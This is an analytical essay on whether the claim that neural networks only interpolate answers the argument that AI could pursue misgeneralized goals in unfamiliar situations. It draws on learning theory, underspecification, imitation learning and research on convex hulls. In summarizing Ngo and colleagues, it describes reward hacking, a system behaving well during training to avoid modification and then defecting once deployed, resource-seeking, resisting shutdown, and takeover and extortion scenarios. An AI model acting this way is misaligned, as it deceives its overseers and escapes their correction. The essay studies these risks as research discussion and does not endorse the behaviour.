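# The view that neural networks only interpolate, as an objection to AI systems pursuing goals in unfamiliar situations

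## The objection and the risk argument it answers

Many people who build machine-learning systems think a neural network works well only on cases close to its training data and tends to fail, sometimes absurdly, on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Some people find this reassuring about one much-discussed danger from advanced AI, that a system could acquire a goal its developers never intended and pursue it against human interests. To do that in circumstances unlike its training, the system would need skills that, on this view, networks don't have there. Whether the reassurance is justified depends on how networks learn and on what the argument for the danger assumes.

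### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of them. Training uses examples to set the parameters. Suppose each example is a pair (x, y), such as a photograph and its correct label. The network takes x and outputs a prediction f(x), and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from y. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, until the function fits the examples.

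The training distribution is the probability distribution that supplies those examples, such as the road scenes that a carmaker's cameras record or the text that a developer collects from the web. Much of the theory of machine learning rests on the i.i.d. assumption, under which training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. A photograph that the network has never processed can still come from the training distribution. "Out of distribution" is therefore a stronger description than "new", because it applies only to inputs or situations that differ systematically from those the training distribution produces. For a network trained on daytime roads, night scenes are out of distribution in their lighting, though perhaps not in the shapes of the cars. A claim that networks fail out of distribution is thus of little use without a description of what has changed.

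Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and the developer's choice of text fixes the training distribution. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second network trained to predict human ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The network's actions help determine which situations it meets during reinforcement learning, so the distribution shifts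 as training goes on. Reinforcement learning also rewards the network for results instead of for resembling existing text, which is the aim of pretraining.

Goal pursuit means behaviour that adjusts to circumstances so as to bring about a particular outcome. A navigation program does this in a small way when it computes a new route after the driver misses a turn, whereas a music box does not. The definition does not require desires or consciousness.

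### The risk argument in its deep-learning form

Earlier writers mostly made the case for catastrophic risk in abstract terms borrowed from classical AI. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restated it for networks trained by current methods. In their scenario, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. The developers pretrain one large network, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) across many kinds of computer work. For simplicity, the paper assumes that training stops before deployment.

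Human raters can reward a network only for what looks good to them, so it sometimes scores better by exploiting their mistakes than by doing the task. One system trained to grab a ball with a claw instead learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. Ngo and colleagues expect such tricks to become harder to catch as systems get better at using information about themselves and the people who supervise them.

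Ngo and colleagues define a network as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. For example, PlaNet, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2018, has a learned representation of its present state and learned models of how actions change that state and of reward. At each step it generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines them towards those with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of some outcome in the environment, that outcome counts as PlaNet's goal. A language model has no such labelled parts, but it could in principle represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its parameters. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how far existing models do so. They claim only that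 it will happen more over time, because planning makes efficient use of limited data and helps most with long tasks.

The most important step here is the claim that these goals will carry over to new situations. The paper's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that developers fine-tuned to follow instructions in English and that then also followed them in French. It seems to have learned something like "follow instructions" in general, and a goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network to represent. By analogy, a more advanced system might apply its goals to longer time spans or more ambitious actions than any in its fine-tuning. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that InstructGPT's pretraining text contained French. Ngo and colleagues partly concede this when they say they expect goals to reach beyond the fine-tuning data "but not necessarily" beyond the pretraining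 data.

Training could give a system the wrong goals in several ways. If raters make the same errors across many tasks, training might reinforce being convincing over being truthful. The system might learn to pursue part of the feedback mechanism, such as the recorded reward. A goal might also happen to correlate with reward. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring resources for its own sake.

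The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the observation that money, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal. A system with a long-range goal and some knowledge of its own training would also have a reason to behave well during training, because high reward leads people to deploy it and leaves its goals unaltered. Once deployed, it could stop behaving well. The paper sketches scenarios in which AI assistants gradually take over the decisions of large organizations, and in which AI systems design new weapons and use them for extortion. It is a position paper, and its authors warn that many of their concepts remain "abstract and informal".

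They also grant that, under the i.i.d. assumption, a sharp change in behavior between training and deployment looks counterintuitive to practitioners. They reply that the system need only detect that its situation has changed. In a test added when they revised the paper, they showed GPT-4 news articles and asked whether each could have been part of its pretraining data, and it classified every one correctly. With explicit dates removed, it still picked up on cues such as a public figure holding a different job. This is some evidence that a network can recognize material from outside its pretraining data, at least when the material differs by date. But the objection concerns whether a network can act effectively in an unfamiliar situation, and recognizing a later news story is weak evidence of that.

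### The objection in three premises

Written out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. A trained network is competent only where its training data reach.
2. The situations in which an AI's own goals could cause catastrophe lie beyond that data.
3. Coherent goal pursuit needs competence in the situation at hand.

So a trained network will not coherently pursue a goal in those situations.

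The argument is valid. By the second premise, any situation in which an AI's own goals could cause catastrophe lies beyond the data. By the first, the network is incompetent there, and by the third, it cannot coherently pursue a goal there. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that some word changes its meaning during the argument.

The problem most likely lies in the word "reach". If the data reach only cases that closely resemble a recorded example, the second premise is easy to believe, since no training set contains a successful AI takeover, but the first becomes a very strong claim about how little networks can do. If the data reach anything a network could assemble from patterns found across the whole web, the first premise looks much safer, but the second becomes doubtful, because persuading people, writing software and earning money all feature heavily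 in that text. For the objection to work, both premises must be true under the same sense of "reach", and of the related word "interpolation".

Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail in a new situation. In capability misgeneralization, it loses its skills and acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The risk argument depends on goal misgeneralization happening in high-stakes situations. Someone who accepts the objection is in effect predicting that capability will fail there first, so that a system with the wrong goal would be too incompetent to make progress toward it.

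Different evidence bears on each premise. The evidence on the first includes learning theory, which shows what good performance in training guarantees and under what assumptions. It also includes experiments that change a network's inputs in a controlled way and measure the effect on its accuracy, and benchmarks made of deliberately unfamiliar tasks.

None of that can settle the second premise, which is a claim about the contents of training data and about what a catastrophe would involve. It could also stop being true. Ngo and colleagues point out that developers may train systems directly on long and open-ended work such as scientific research or running a large organization, and every step in that direction brings more of the dangerous situations inside the data. (They note that live training on such tasks could do damage before the system had finished learning, and suggest recorded human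 behaviour as a partial substitute.)

The third premise depends partly on what counts as pursuing a goal. Some competence is surely necessary, but a person who moves to a country without speaking the language can still look for work, clumsily, and nobody would say they had stopped pursuing a goal. The question is how much competence an agent needs, and at what. Experiments that put trained agents into altered environments help answer this, because they show whether an agent's behavior becomes incoherent or stays directed at some outcome.

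Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion covers only harm from an AI coherently pursuing its own goals in unfamiliar situations. It leaves open whether catastrophe could happen in other ways.

### Who holds it, and in what form

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data, has argued forcefully for the first premise. In June 2024, while working at Google, he told the physicist Sean Carroll on the Mindscape podcast that language models are big curves fitted to data points and can only interpolate between those points. To make a model reliable, he said, developers have to densely sample the space of queries it will face. He described an early version of GPT-4 that was asked whether one kilogram of steel or two kilograms of feathers weighs more. It answered that they weigh the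 same, because that is the answer to the familiar riddle. Developers fixed this case by teaching the model the new pattern, which in Chollet's picture just adds another point to the curve. He also denied that language models can plan or reason. In his view, they retrieve memorized programs, which fail when a task changes so much that they no longer apply.

The objection seems to follow from those claims, but when Carroll asked about the threat of AI taking over the world, Chollet gave different reasons for dismissing it. He said that AGI does not exist and that nothing available leads to it. He also said that intelligence is "just a pathfinding ability" and does not come with goals or values. Even if AGI existed, he argued, someone would have to engineer the danger deliberately, by giving a machine autonomous senses and actions, its own values and the power to set its own goals.

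Chollet's first reason depends indirectly on interpolation, since he thinks language models will not lead to AGI because curve fitting handles novelty so badly. But he does not state how long this limit would offer protection. He told Carroll that the missing invention might arrive the following year, and he was about to launch a competition with over $1 million in prizes to encourage it. His second reason does not depend on interpolation. He expects even a machine that generalized superbly to be harmless because it would lack goals, whereas the objection is about machines that generalize too poorly to pursue the goals they have. Ngo and colleagues directly disagree with his second reason, arguing that nobody needs to install a goal because training selects whatever internal goals go with high reward. So Chollet holds a strong form of the first premise but does not use it to make the full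 argument. He was also speaking before the first reasoning models came out later that year.

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, came closer to connecting the two subjects in a 2022 interview. His interviewer, who disagreed with him on most points, described him as impressed by recent progress but entirely dismissive of existential risk, and attributed the dismissal to his doubts about understanding, generalization and compositionality (the ability to combine known parts into new wholes). That link comes from the interviewer's summary, and the passages the interviewer singled out are about capability. Millière suggested, for instance, that one could reasonably regard arithmetic as within the training distribution of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, because their training text discusses it so much, so their success at it need not show broad generalization. He also said it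 would give him pause if models much like those of 2022 reached human level on the hardest benchmarks, including ARC.

Vael Gates's *Interviews* (2022) reports 97 conversations with less prominent researchers, held in February and March of that year. Gates picked 92 of the participants at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates asked them about the alignment argument, which holds that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five of the 97 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 16 did both.

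The most common reasons given for rejecting it were that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, that humans have alignment problems too, that testing would catch failures before release, that designers would not choose such an objective, and that alignment need not be perfect. A second question was about systems that resist being shut down or limited because this would obstruct their goals. The most common replies were that designers would avoid the problem when choosing the loss function and that humans or other AI systems would monitor such systems.

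The interpolation objection is not among the most common reasons for rejecting either argument. This is weaker evidence of its rarity than it may seem, because both questions asked participants to suppose a highly intelligent system, and a researcher who doubts that networks can handle unfamiliar situations would more naturally object to the supposition itself. Gates asked about that separately, and about 22% of participants thought humanity would never develop AGI. Their most common reason was that they could not see it coming from current progress, which may include worries about generalization along with much else. The counts are also rough, since one person assigned most of the categories and nobody checked them systematically.

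Many researchers may never have needed a reply to the risk argument because they had not heard it. In *Interviews*, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, similarly found three years later that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Its respondents clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Chollet's answer to Carroll fits the first view, since he said that AGI would be a tool until somebody engineered it to be more.

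## What learning theory guarantees and what it leaves open

The first premise can seem too obvious to need an argument to somebody trained in statistical learning theory. A lookup table of the training examples scores perfectly on those examples and is useless on any other. Generalization means doing well on examples outside the training set, and the standard theorems establish it only for new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. People who have spent years with those theorems naturally come to think that networks work only on the training distribution.

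### The standard guarantee

The simplest theorem of this kind concerns a finite collection H of candidate functions, known as a hypothesis class. A learning algorithm looks at n training examples and picks one function from H. Its training error is the fraction of those examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. Under the i.i.d. assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

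true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

where |H| is the number of functions in the class. Suppose H contains one million functions, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00084, and the square root of that is about 0.029. So if the chosen function makes no mistakes in training, we can be 95% confident that its true error is at most 2.9%.

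The proof starts with a single function whose true error is p. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each training example is like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability p, and the training error is the average of n independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality implies that this average falls short of p by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). But the algorithm chose its function after seeing the data, so it may have chosen one whose training error is low by chance. To allow for this, we add up this bound over all the functions in H, which gives |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε produces the square root in the theorem.

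The coin-tossing step relies on both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. Independence makes the average settle near its expected value, and identical distribution makes that expected value equal to the error rate on later examples. If the later examples come from a different distribution, the average still settles near the error rate on the old distribution, which may be very different from the rate on the new one. More data from the old distribution shrinks the margin, almost to zero with ten billion examples, but the theorem still covers only that distribution.

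For networks of modern size, this theorem is not much use even on i.i.d. data. A network with one billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. With 10,000 examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 745 on the error rate, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Sharper bounds exist, but Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, still called the success of deep networks on fresh examples "not well understood". Practitioners who trust a large network on i.i.d. data are therefore already relying on more than this theorem.

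### What universal approximation covers

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show, roughly, that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. *The Extrapolation Problem*, an online essay, argues that today's networks break down outside the bounded region their training data occupy, and that adding data only widens the region. One reader cited the theorems in reply. Another commenter, who claimed to be a machine-learning professor, answered that the theorems assume a bounded domain and are therefore basically about interpolation.

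The professor's point is correct. For a function on the numbers between −10 and 10, such a theorem implies that some network approximates it closely throughout that range. The theorem places no condition on the network's output at 11. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that arbitrary precision is possible only in the limit of infinitely large models, so a real network retains some error even within that range.

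The first reader's better reply was that a network could approximate the procedure of extrapolating, taking partial data as input and producing a sensible continuation. A language model does something like this when it reads a few examples in a prompt and continues the pattern. What looks like extrapolation from the examples may therefore be interpolation between prompts. But we still need to know which prompts are close enough to those in training.

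It is sometimes possible to prove that a network will fail. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, a nonlinearity that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Given a single number as input, such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond the last bend it continues in a straight line, so it cannot follow a sine wave forever. The same network could follow a straight trend at any distance from the training examples, so the proof of failure depends on the shape of the target as well as on that distance.

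### A bound for a changed distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one setting, the source, should work in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. For yes-or-no classification, they prove that every classifier in a class H satisfies

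target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the ordinary true error from before, which i.i.d. theory can control.

The divergence d measures how different the two settings look to classifiers in H. Take any two classifiers and compare how often they disagree with each other on source emails with how often they disagree on target emails. The largest gap over all such pairs is ½d. A developer can estimate it without knowing which of the new emails are spam, because it depends only on whether classifiers agree. (Estimating it from samples adds a further error term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

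λ is the error of the best joint hypothesis, meaning the single classifier in H with the lowest sum of source error and target error. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and the old users wanted them, no filter that looks only at the email can satisfy everyone, and λ will be large. Measuring it would require correct labels from the target, so in practice people usually have to assume that it is small.

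The proof is short. If our classifier and the best joint one both make few mistakes on the source, they mostly agree there. By the definition of d, they cannot disagree much more often on the target. The best joint classifier is mostly right on the target, so ours must be too.

For instance, if the source error is 0.03, the half-divergence is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, the target error is at most 0.17. If the half-divergence is 0.95 instead, the bound is 1.02, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The half-divergence alone reaches 1 if H contains two classifiers that always agree on the source and always disagree on the target. A more flexible class is more likely to contain such a pair, so the bound is especially likely to be vacuous for large networks.

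Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with separate terms for a change in the inputs and a change in the rule that determines the right answers. I think this separation helps in assessing the objection, because arithmetic and physics stay the same in an unfamiliar situation. For skills that depend on them, the inputs may look strange while the rule is the same as in training.

### No guarantee of success, no guarantee of failure

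Suppose, for example, that the training inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" for those above 0.5. The later inputs are numbers between 10 and 11, and the same rule applies. Classifier A answers "yes" to everything above 0.5. Classifier B answers "yes" only between 0.5 and 1. Both are perfect in training. If H contains both, the half-divergence is 1, because they agree on every training input and disagree on every later one. λ is 0, because A is perfect in both settings. So the bound limits each classifier's target error to 1, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. A actually makes no errors on the later inputs, while B gets every one wrong.

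Learning theory supports Krueger's point that no one can guarantee good out-of-distribution performance without assuming something about the new data. That is a good reason not to rely on a network in an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't establish the first premise, that networks are incompetent beyond their data.

Counting the functions that fit the training data does not close this gap. Maier and colleagues point out that vastly more functions fit a finite training sample than are optimal for the real distribution. If that were enough reason to expect failure in unfamiliar situations, we should also expect failure on fresh examples from the training distribution, where networks do well. Training does not select at random among the functions that fit. The network's design and the learning algorithm favour some of them, a tendency known as inductive bias. Whether this bias favours functions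 like A or functions like B depends on the network and on the change in question. It can favour the wrong ones, as with the insect recognizers Maier and colleagues mention, which fail on unusual backgrounds because they learned to associate insects with foliage.

The same limit applies to good conduct. If developers observe a system behaving honestly in 10,000 randomly chosen test cases, they can conclude from the i.i.d. bound that dishonesty will be rare in further cases of the same kind. The bound does not cover a deployment that differs from the tests, for instance in how closely anyone is watching. So anyone who cites the theory to doubt that skills carry over should also doubt that good behaviour does. Learning theory neither predicts nor rules out the goal misgeneralization that the risk argument needs.

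### Underspecification

Classifiers A and B illustrate a general problem called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The developer cannot tell these predictors apart by their test scores, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

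Their simplest case is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the data determine only that difference. Both β = 0.7 with D = 2.5 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 give 0.3 per day. They fit the early data equally well, but about 11% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 58% in the second. Even though the model has exactly the right form, the early data can't determine how large the peak will be.

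D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard neural-network image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The first premise predicts the large fall in average accuracy for this change in the inputs. The wider spread shows that the networks differed in ways that their nearly identical scores on ordinary images did not reveal.

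In another experiment, one closer to conduct, they fine-tuned 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Versions that did the task about equally well therefore differed a lot in how much they relied on gender stereotypes, which the task score did not measure.

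Krueger argues that this ambiguity matters more for alignment than for capability. If we only want a task done, any solution that does it may be acceptable, but people often also care about behavior that the training objective leaves open. I find this plausible, though the pixelated images show that skill can be underspecified too. Extra information would help in either case. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that minimizing training error is not enough to guarantee out-of-distribution generalization, and that reliable methods need additional knowledge about the task.

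### When a system's actions change its inputs

Each action an agent takes affects the situation it faces next, whereas the inputs discussed so far did not depend on what the system did. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what happens when a system learns by copying an expert. Its training examples are situations the expert encountered, such as a skilled driver's view from the middle of the road. If the learner drifts towards the verge, it faces a view the driver never encountered, and it may make another mistake there.

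If a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and the task lasts T steps, then the learner could make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability of roughly ε at most at each. After that mistake, it could do badly on up to T steps. Its total loss, counting at most one unit per step, can therefore exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, that amount is 25, or half of all the steps. If mistakes did not compound, it would be εT, or 0.5.

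The 25 is an upper bound, and the actual number of mistakes may be far lower. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, confirm that mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems. In one, a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, and must then continue from its own output. Their formula for this case gives about 9.4 expected mistakes at the same values of ε and T. Language models have a similar mismatch, since they are pretrained on text that people wrote and then have to continue text they generated themselves. Such compounding of mistakes is probably the best theoretical support for the objection, because a takeover would presumably take many steps.

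The same paper describes a remedy in which the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. The excess cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only linearly with T. If a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the improvement disappears.

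The guarantee for imitation doesn't automatically carry over to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also exposes a network to the consequences of its own mistakes, so there is less reason to expect quadratic growth for a reasoning model than for a pure imitator. Deployment can still change the distribution again. For example, Maier and colleagues describe a recommendation system that alters its users' behaviour.

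### Recent theory for language models

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on obscure programming languages, still cites the work of Ben-David and colleagues as a theoretical foundation for out-of-distribution generalization. Newer theory has made progress mainly by specifying what changes between the training and test data.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) considers tasks that are new as wholes but consist of familiar steps. It bounds the error on such a task by the sum of the error rates on individual steps, with a gap that depends on how flexible the class of models is. If a new problem has 20 steps, and the model gets each kind wrong 0.5% of the time, the sum is 10%. This guarantee covers one important kind of novelty. Its main limitation, the same one Ross and Bagnell identified, is that the step error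 rates assume all the preceding text is correct. The paper offers no distributional guarantee about how the model's own output drifts.

Other results are exact but apply to much simpler models. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) derives an explicit formula for the error after a shift and shows that the error depends on the shift's direction and shape. The formula covers only single-layer transformers. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

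Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, prove that how a transformer encodes position can affect how well it handles unfamiliar input. They describe each written-out search for a solution by twelve features, such as the depth of the search tree and how often the search backtracks, and measure how far these features shift between training and test. They then analyze cases where part of a search appears later in the text than it did in training. If the transformer encodes absolute positions, the change in position almost surely alters how strongly the words in that part attend to one another. When this sends an exact-match lookup to the wrong place, the error cannot fall below a fixed level. If the transformer uses an encoding that depends on relative position, these attention strengths stay the same and the error has an upper bound.

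Under a further assumption, the paper also derives a minimum error for search trees deeper than a certain multiple of the number of layers. Experiments with 54 small transformers on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, support these bounds. The minimum error depends on the depth of the search, so it looks more like a limit on how much computation the network can do than an effect of unfamiliar inputs. If so, adding deep searches to the training data would not remove it.

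## What interpolation can mean

Practitioners often express the first premise by calling networks interpolators. Justin Skycak, in *Models Are Just Data Interpolators*, compares asking a model to extrapolate to "asking a pig to fly". The word "interpolate" is clear enough for single numbers. A model trained on the inputs 10 and 20 interpolates at 14 and extrapolates at 25. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) applies this idea to networks by drawing a straight line through two training inputs. Points between the inputs count as interpolation, and points beyond them count as extrapolation. But a real training set may have millions of examples with thousands of coordinates each, and almost no new input lies on a line between two of them. People have extended the word to such cases in at least five ways, and an input often counts as interpolation under one definition but not another.

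The objection works only if "interpolation" is defined so that current networks are limited to it and that limit would stop them from pursuing a goal in a new situation.

### Fitting every training example

In statistics, a function interpolates its training data if it passes through every point, so its training error is zero. This describes the function's output only at the training examples.

Textbooks used to warn against such exact fits, because if some labels are wrong, a function that reproduces them all has learned the mistakes too and should do badly on new data. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) points out that deep networks do well anyway. Mikhail Belkin and other theorists have studied this surprising result, often calling it benign overfitting. Mitra explains it with a much simpler method, which averages the labels of nearby training examples and gives an example unlimited weight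 as its distance shrinks to zero. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by the distance, and the training set includes a cat photo labelled "dog". For that exact photo, the method answers "dog". For a new photo at distance 0.5 from it and distance 1 from each of four correctly labelled cat photos, "dog" gets a weight of 2 and "cat" gets 4, so the method answers "cat". The wrong label changes the answer only for photos very close to the mislabelled one.

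Many image classifiers interpolate in this sense. In an exercise in Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, a small network learns to fit MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, even with all the labels shuffled. Language models generally can't reach zero error on their pretraining text, because the same opening words continue differently in different documents. Neither fact has much to do with goals. Classifiers A and B, from the discussion of learning theory, both fitted their training data perfectly, but one then got every later input right and the other got every one wrong.

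### The convex hull

The convex hull of some nails in a board is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. More generally, a point x is in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N

for some weights λ that are all at least 0 and add up to 1. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as lying inside the hull of the training inputs, and they warn readers not to confuse it with zero training error. Their main claim is that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never interpolate.

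A simple bound shows why the number of dimensions matters so much. Suppose there are n training points with d coordinates each, and the coordinates are independent and continuous. On the first coordinate, the new point's value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, so it is the lowest or the highest with probability 2/(n + 1). Otherwise it falls within the range of the training data. The probability that this happens on every coordinate is

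((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values averaged, so a point that is out of range on even one coordinate is outside the hull. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of interpolating. With n = 1,000, the bound is about 21% for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and about 0.2% for d = 3,072, the number of colour values in a small photograph from the CIFAR dataset.

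The hull is usually far smaller than the box formed by these ranges. For example, if the data are the points one unit from the origin in both directions along every axis, their hull in two dimensions is a diamond that fills half the surrounding square. In d dimensions, the hull fills 1/d! of the surrounding box, or about one part in 3.6 million when d is ten.

With 50,000 training examples, closer to the real size of these datasets, the box bound rises to about 97% for MNIST and 88% for CIFAR, too loose to be useful. Balestriero and colleagues instead use a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points distributed uniformly in a ball. As the dimension d grows, the probability of interpolating approaches 1 if the number of examples is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if it is below. The theorem concerns a limit, but as a rough guide, 50,000 examples would be enough for about 42 dimensions,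 while 784 dimensions would need around 10^115 examples.

Images are not spread uniformly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also checked real ones from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept only some of the pixels, by cutting a patch from the centre or shrinking the whole image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels and became negligible well before full size. They found a similar drop in ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each picture by 512 numbers. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images were in the hull. The share fell to 21% with 20 numbers and approximately zero with 30.

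Networks are not limited to interpolation in this sense, because they classify test images accurately even though nearly all of those images are outside the convex hull of the training images. Being inside the hull also isn't a good sign that an image is familiar. The pixel-by-pixel average of all the training images is inside the hull, but it is a blur that resembles none of them.

### A learned manifold

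This result doesn't refute Chollet's claim, because he means interpolation along a manifold rather than between pixel values. He notes in his textbook that the pixel average of two handwritten digits usually isn't a digit. A manifold is a lower-dimensional shape within a larger space, such as a smooth curve in a plane, and any small enough piece of it looks flat. There are 256^784 possible MNIST-sized images, and almost none of them look like digits. Those that do are connected, so one digit can change gradually into another through images that all look at least roughly like digits. According to the manifold hypothesis, all natural data, including language, have this kind of structure.

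In Chollet's account, training bends the network's function until it approximately follows the manifold. The network can then handle a new input by relating it to nearby training examples on the manifold. This requires the examples to cover the manifold densely.

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the objection that data can have low-dimensional structure. They generated data along a one-dimensional curve that twisted through several dimensions. The number of examples needed for new points on the curve to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve.

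Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that interpolation should not be judged in flat space. For example, two units in a network might respond to a position x with strengths e^(−x²/2) and e^(−(x−1)²/2). Training examples at positions 0 and 1 then produce the activities (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). A test example at 0.5 is between them in position, but it produces (0.88, 0.88), whereas the midpoint of the straight line between the training activities is (0.80, 0.80). The test example's activities are therefore outside the convex hull of the training activities.

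To recover the underlying positions, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the activities of the 128 units just before the final classification. A second network, an autoencoder, then compressed these activities into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed them. With 4 or 8 numbers, the classifier worked about as well on the reconstructed activities as on the originals. In the space of those few numbers, nearly all test images were inside the hull of the training images. The two papers largely agree on the measurements, since the ResNet18 figures also show most images inside the hull in 10 dimensions, but they disagree about which dimensions to count.

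With 16 numbers, only about half the test images were in the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with a simpler measure, the distance to the nearest training example. Distance predicted errors much better. Test images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it but close to an example were usually classified correctly. This pattern did not hold for some distance measures in the networks that had learned CIFAR-10 poorly. The more accurate networks also needed fewer dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that the best networks represent images so that new ones are close to training images, and that they are no better at extrapolating.

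Chollet calls this kind of ability local generalization. Unlike a lookup table, which does not generalize at all, a system with local generalization can handle "known unknowns", such as new lighting or camera angles, if its training data vary in those respects. Broad generalization means handling situations that the designers did not anticipate within one wide domain, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization, which Chollet attributes to humans and some animals, means adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data. In a 2017 blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, he illustrated the difference between local and extreme generalization with the example of landing a rocket on the moon. He argued that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches, whereas people could work out the physics and succeed within a few. The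 current edition of his textbook still puts deep learning at the local level, apart from newer systems that search or learn while working on a problem.

A network restricted to local generalization would struggle badly to pursue a goal in a truly unfamiliar situation, so this sense meets the second condition. It is much less clear that it meets the first. Chollet argues that a network is a curve fitted to points, because gradient descent requires it to be a smooth function. But smoothness alone doesn't limit a network to local generalization, as the earlier case of a network following a straight trend shows.

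Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment is better evidence, but it covers only small image classifiers tested on images from the training distribution. It also creates a difficulty for the objection, because if better networks bring more new cases close to old ones, then how unfamiliar a situation is depends partly on the network. An instruction in French and its English equivalent share hardly any words, but they could be close together in InstructGPT's internal representation, which might be why it could follow both.

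### The density of the training distribution

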